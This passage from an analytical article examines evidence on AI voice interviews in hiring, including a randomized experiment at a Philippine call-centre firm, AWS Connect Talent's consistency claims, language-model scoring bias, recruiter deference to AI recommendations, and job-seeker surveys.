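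Another possible explanation, based on the transcripts, is that recruiters may have ended interviews with some people they would have hired after a full conversation. Recruiters ended about 25 per cent of their interviews early because the applicant didn't meet some requirement, such as living close enough, compared with about 7 per cent for the software.

Recruiters may also have judged the two kinds of interview differently, because they conducted the human interviews themselves but only reviewed the AI ones. They gave AI interviews an average rating of 2.01 and their own 1.90, mainly because they gave AI interviews fewer of the lowest ratings. A recruiter who has just struggled through an awkward call may rate it more harshly than one who listens to a recording of it. Since recruiters always knew who had conducted each interview, the experiment can't separate this effect from the quality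 of the information.

The AI interviews didn't speed up hiring. Among people who applied remotely and got a job, the AI interviews took place sooner, but the median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days, compared with 2.6 days after a human interview. The whole process took a median of 22 days with AI and 19 without. Recruiters still need time to review interviews they didn't conduct, so a retailer that has to fill its shifts by December should plan for the longer wait.

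### What random assignment can and cannot establish

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, such as motivation. If employers had chosen whom to send to the software, the AI group might have had better applicants from the start. With random assignment, if the groups differ in offers by more than chance would produce, the cause must be the interviewer or something that changed along with the interviewer, such as who reviewed the recording.

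Jabarian and Henkel also counted every applicant in the group the firm had assigned them to, whether or not they finished the interview. In the transcripts, about 5 per cent of AI interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to software, and 7 per cent because the system failed. Leaving these people out would have made the AI's results look better. The researchers also registered their plan in advance, in *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI* (2025), dated the day the experiment began, which makes it harder to pick a favourable outcome afterwards.

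According to the paper, PSG supplied the data but had no part in the analysis. In August 2025, after the study, Jabarian accepted an unpaid position as the firm's chief AI economist and agreed to five more years of research with it. This relationship is a reason to replicate the study at another company, though the random assignment and the advance plan limit how much any sympathy for the firm could have affected the results.

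The experiment's results are less applicable to the hypothetical retailer than the headline figures suggest. PSG had a steady supply of vacancies, so its recruiters could offer a job to almost anyone they considered good enough. The retailer advances 100 of its 400 applicants, however well they interview. It would benefit only if the AI interviews helped it choose a better 100, which the experiment didn't test.

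The jobs were different too. A call-centre worker talks to strangers on the telephone in English, so a telephone interview is close to a sample of the work, which it isn't for someone who stacks shelves. Jabarian told Chicago Booth that voice AI is probably best suited for now to high-volume, structured roles. Shop work is high-volume, but it depends less on fluent speech.

The results don't show how AI interviews affect Black, Latino or disabled applicants in the United States. All the applicants were in the Philippines, and the main results are averages for whole groups. Offers could rise by ten per thousand on average and still fall for applicants whose speech the software transcribes badly. PSG's software also differed from Connect Talent. The firm supplied its interview guide, whereas AWS's agents draft a new plan from each job description.

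Finally, no software score influenced who got an offer in the experiment. To copy it, the retailer would have to hide Connect Talent's scores and have a recruiter review all 400 interviews. A retailer that sorts applicants by score and reviews only the top 100 can't cite these results in its defence.

### Who chose the software, and who felt discriminated against

Of the applicants who chose their interviewer, 78 per cent chose the AI. Even among those who applied in person and told a recruiter their choice, 69 per cent did. Convenience probably explains much of this, because the software could interview people immediately. The software also phoned applicants who hadn't replied to the invitation, explained how it worked and then asked which interviewer they preferred, so some people made their choice during that call.

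Applicants who chose the AI had slightly lower test scores, averaging 3.1 out of 6 in English and 47.5 out of 100 in reasoning, compared with 3.4 and 49.8 for those who chose a recruiter. An employer could therefore use the choice itself to help judge an applicant. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes how Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi modelled this with data from the same partnership. In their model, when employers use the choice this way, they and strong applicants gain, and weaker applicants lose.

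This is another reason for the retailer not to tell its recruiter why some applicants had a telephone interview. But the retailer may be reluctant to withhold this information, because in the model, if employers ignore the choice of interview, applicants gain from having a choice and employers hire more poor matches.

The finding on gender comes from a survey that 14 per cent of the invited applicants completed. About 3 per cent of respondents in the AI group felt the interviewer had discriminated against them because of their gender, compared with about 6 per cent in the human group. Chance would produce such a gap about one time in fifty, but only 22 people in the human group reported discrimination, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Jabarian cited the result to Chicago Booth as a sign that the AI had avoided some of the biases found in other studies. The survey is better evidence of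 how applicants felt than of who got the jobs. A woman can find an interviewer polite and still score lower because a criterion favours men, which is the kind of effect disparate-impact law addresses.

### AWS's claim of consistency and adaptive questions

AWS says that Connect Talent evaluates all candidates consistently, but its questions depend on each applicant's answers. Employers have reason to want consistency, because a 1994 meta-analysis by McDaniel and colleagues, which Jabarian and Henkel cite, found that structured interviews identify good workers better than unstructured ones. A widely used 1997 review by Campion, Palmer and Campion listed limits on prompting and follow-up questions among the features of a structured interview, so an interviewer that adapts its questions loses some of the benefit of structure.

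But employers rarely have a perfectly structured interview to compare with the software. PSG's recruiters had a guide but often departed from it. *When Consistency Beats Intelligence*, a blog post about a January 2026 version of the study, reports that the software's questions had a similarity of 0.59 to the guide's, compared with 0.43 for the recruiters' questions, on a scale where 1 means identical. The software also covered topics in a more regular order, with a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.33 for recruiters.

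The 2026 version of the paper calls this "controlled variance", meaning that the interviews were more consistent but still adapted to each applicant. So interviews with adaptive questions can be more consistent than those conducted by ordinary recruiters. They still vary a good deal, since 0.59 is well below 1.

These figures describe the questions, while AWS's claim is about the evaluation. An interviewer could ask 400 people the same questions and grade their answers erratically, or grade every answer by the same standard after giving some applicants an easier interview. Suppose two applicants both say they once calmed an angry customer. The agent asks one of them how, and she describes offering a refund. It doesn't ask the other, so he never mentions that he did the same. Even a perfectly consistent grader would give her the higher score.

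Consistent grading can also reward the wrong thing. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on recruitment software, warns that a fluent AI interview may still reward a communication style unrelated to job performance.

### Bias and chance in software scores

Rao and colleagues found that language models gave Indian job seekers' interview transcripts lower scores than British ones. The gap remained when the researchers removed identifying details, and it was linked to features of language such as complex sentences and varied vocabulary. When they changed only the names in the Indian transcripts, to suggest a different gender, caste or region, the scores didn't change significantly. Hiding names on AWS's dashboard would therefore not remove such a gap.

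Human recruiters may have the same preference. In the Philippine experiment, applicants who used richer vocabulary and more complex sentences were more likely to get offers from recruiters who had interviewed them in person or by telephone. Rewarding such language may be reasonable for a job that consists of talking, but a retailer would have trouble showing that either a recruiter or a language model should reward it when hiring for a stockroom job.

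Software can also select different people when it repeats the same task. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) tested this with résumés, comparing a single judgement by a language model with an exchange between two AI agents, one representing the candidate and one the employer. The two methods passed similar numbers of applications but not the same ones, and some selections changed when the researchers repeated the same procedure. The résumés were artificial and came from one collection of job postings, so the result doesn't give an error rate for interviews.

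The retailer could measure this if AWS let it score the same 400 transcripts twice. If only 85 applicants were in the top 100 both times, the other 15 places would have depended on chance. The retailer would still advance 100 applicants in either run, and a bias audit might show almost the same ratios for both.

### Whether recruiters follow the software

AWS says recruiters make the final decision, which assumes they are willing to disagree with a score. One experiment suggests that many people follow biased recommendations even when the choice is theirs. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people online to choose among résumés for 16 occupations. Some participants saw recommendations that the researchers had designed to favour candidates of a particular race.

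Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose white, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants chose that group's candidates up to 90 per cent of the time. In some conditions the bias affected even people who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant. The participants weren't making real hires and didn't face the consequences of their choices, so professional recruiters might resist biased recommendations more. But recruiters with 400 interviews to review have a stronger reason to follow them to save time.

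People don't always defer to software. Jabarian and Henkel cite studies in which radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and judges frequently overrode AI recommendations. PSG's recruiters were also somewhat wary of interviews conducted by AI. A rating one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by about 10 percentage points after a human interview and by about 7 after an AI interview, when recruiters relied more on the English test. The recruiters gave these ratings themselves, so the finding shows caution about an AI interviewer but not how they would have treated an AI score.

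Following a score can sometimes help applicants. In a 2024 experiment on tech hiring, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci found that recruiters rated women lower than men when they didn't see AI scores, and that showing them the scores closed the gap. Whether following the scores helps applicants therefore depends on whether the scores are fairer than the recruiter's own ratings, and AWS has published no evidence on that.

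The retailer could test how much its recruiter defers to the scores by showing them for a random 200 applicants and hiding them for the other 200. The recruiter would read every transcript and advance 50 applicants from each half. Suppose 45 of the 50 have scores in the top quarter of their half when the scores are visible, but only 30 do when they are hidden. The scores would then be changing decisions that the recruiter believes are independent. This result would also be useful evidence under the California, Colorado and EU rules that depend on genuine human involvement.

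### What job seekers say about AI interviews

Surveys find more reluctance than the experiment did. The Global Recruiter's *AI Job Interviews Prove Unpopular* (2026) reported in November that 69.1 per cent of British workers are uneasy about a first interview with an AI. The figure comes from a survey of 1,000 full-time workers by Careerminds UK, a careers company. In the article, the company's adviser recommends that employers use AI to support recruiters, not replace them.

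The answers show that the headline is too strong:

| Response to a first interview with an AI | Share |
|---|---:|
| Would continue without hesitation | 30.9% |
| Would continue but feel uncomfortable | 33.4% |
| Would decide according to the role or salary | 24.5% |
| Would probably or definitely withdraw | 11.2% |

The 69.1 per cent includes everyone who didn't choose the first answer, so someone who would take an AI interview for a well-paid job but not for a badly paid one counts as uneasy. Only 44.6 per cent said they would feel uncomfortable or withdraw.

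If the retailer's applicants felt the same way, about 45 of the 400 would leave before anyone spoke to them. But the survey asked workers to imagine an interview, and people who need a job may behave differently. The experiment's applicants were looking for work, and most of those who could choose picked the software. However, they were in another country and had just applied to a firm that could interview them immediately.

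Other surveys measure related but different attitudes. In May, Burleigh (2026) reported in *Fortune* that four in ten candidates had left hiring rounds that required an AI interview. Gartner's *Just 26% of Job Applicants Trust AI Will Fairly Evaluate Them* (2025) is about trust in AI evaluation, but people can distrust a process and still go through with it. In a YouGov poll reported in TechRadar's *Workers are hitting back at employer plans to use AI*, 64 per cent of Britons rejected AI for filtering applications, which need not involve an interview.

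In a November poll of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries, 52 per cent of employers said they already use structured AI interviews, according to Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026). The poll was run by Greenhouse, which sells hiring software and so benefits if AI interviews seem normal. Greenhouse argues that AI interviews give a chance to people who would otherwise never speak to anyone, since 97 per cent of applications don't lead to a conversation. That is the best argument for them from an applicant's point of view, provided somebody considers what the applicant said.

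Greenhouse also surveyed 2,832 job seekers. Human Resources Director's *AI in hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation* (2026) reports that they would accept AI interviews, but only with human review and clear rules. Greenhouse advises employers to have a recruiter review the scores before anyone advances or is rejected. PSG's software told applicants at the start of the call that a recruiter would evaluate their interview. If the retailer put the same statement in its invitation, it would be untrue for the 300 people whose transcripts nobody opened.
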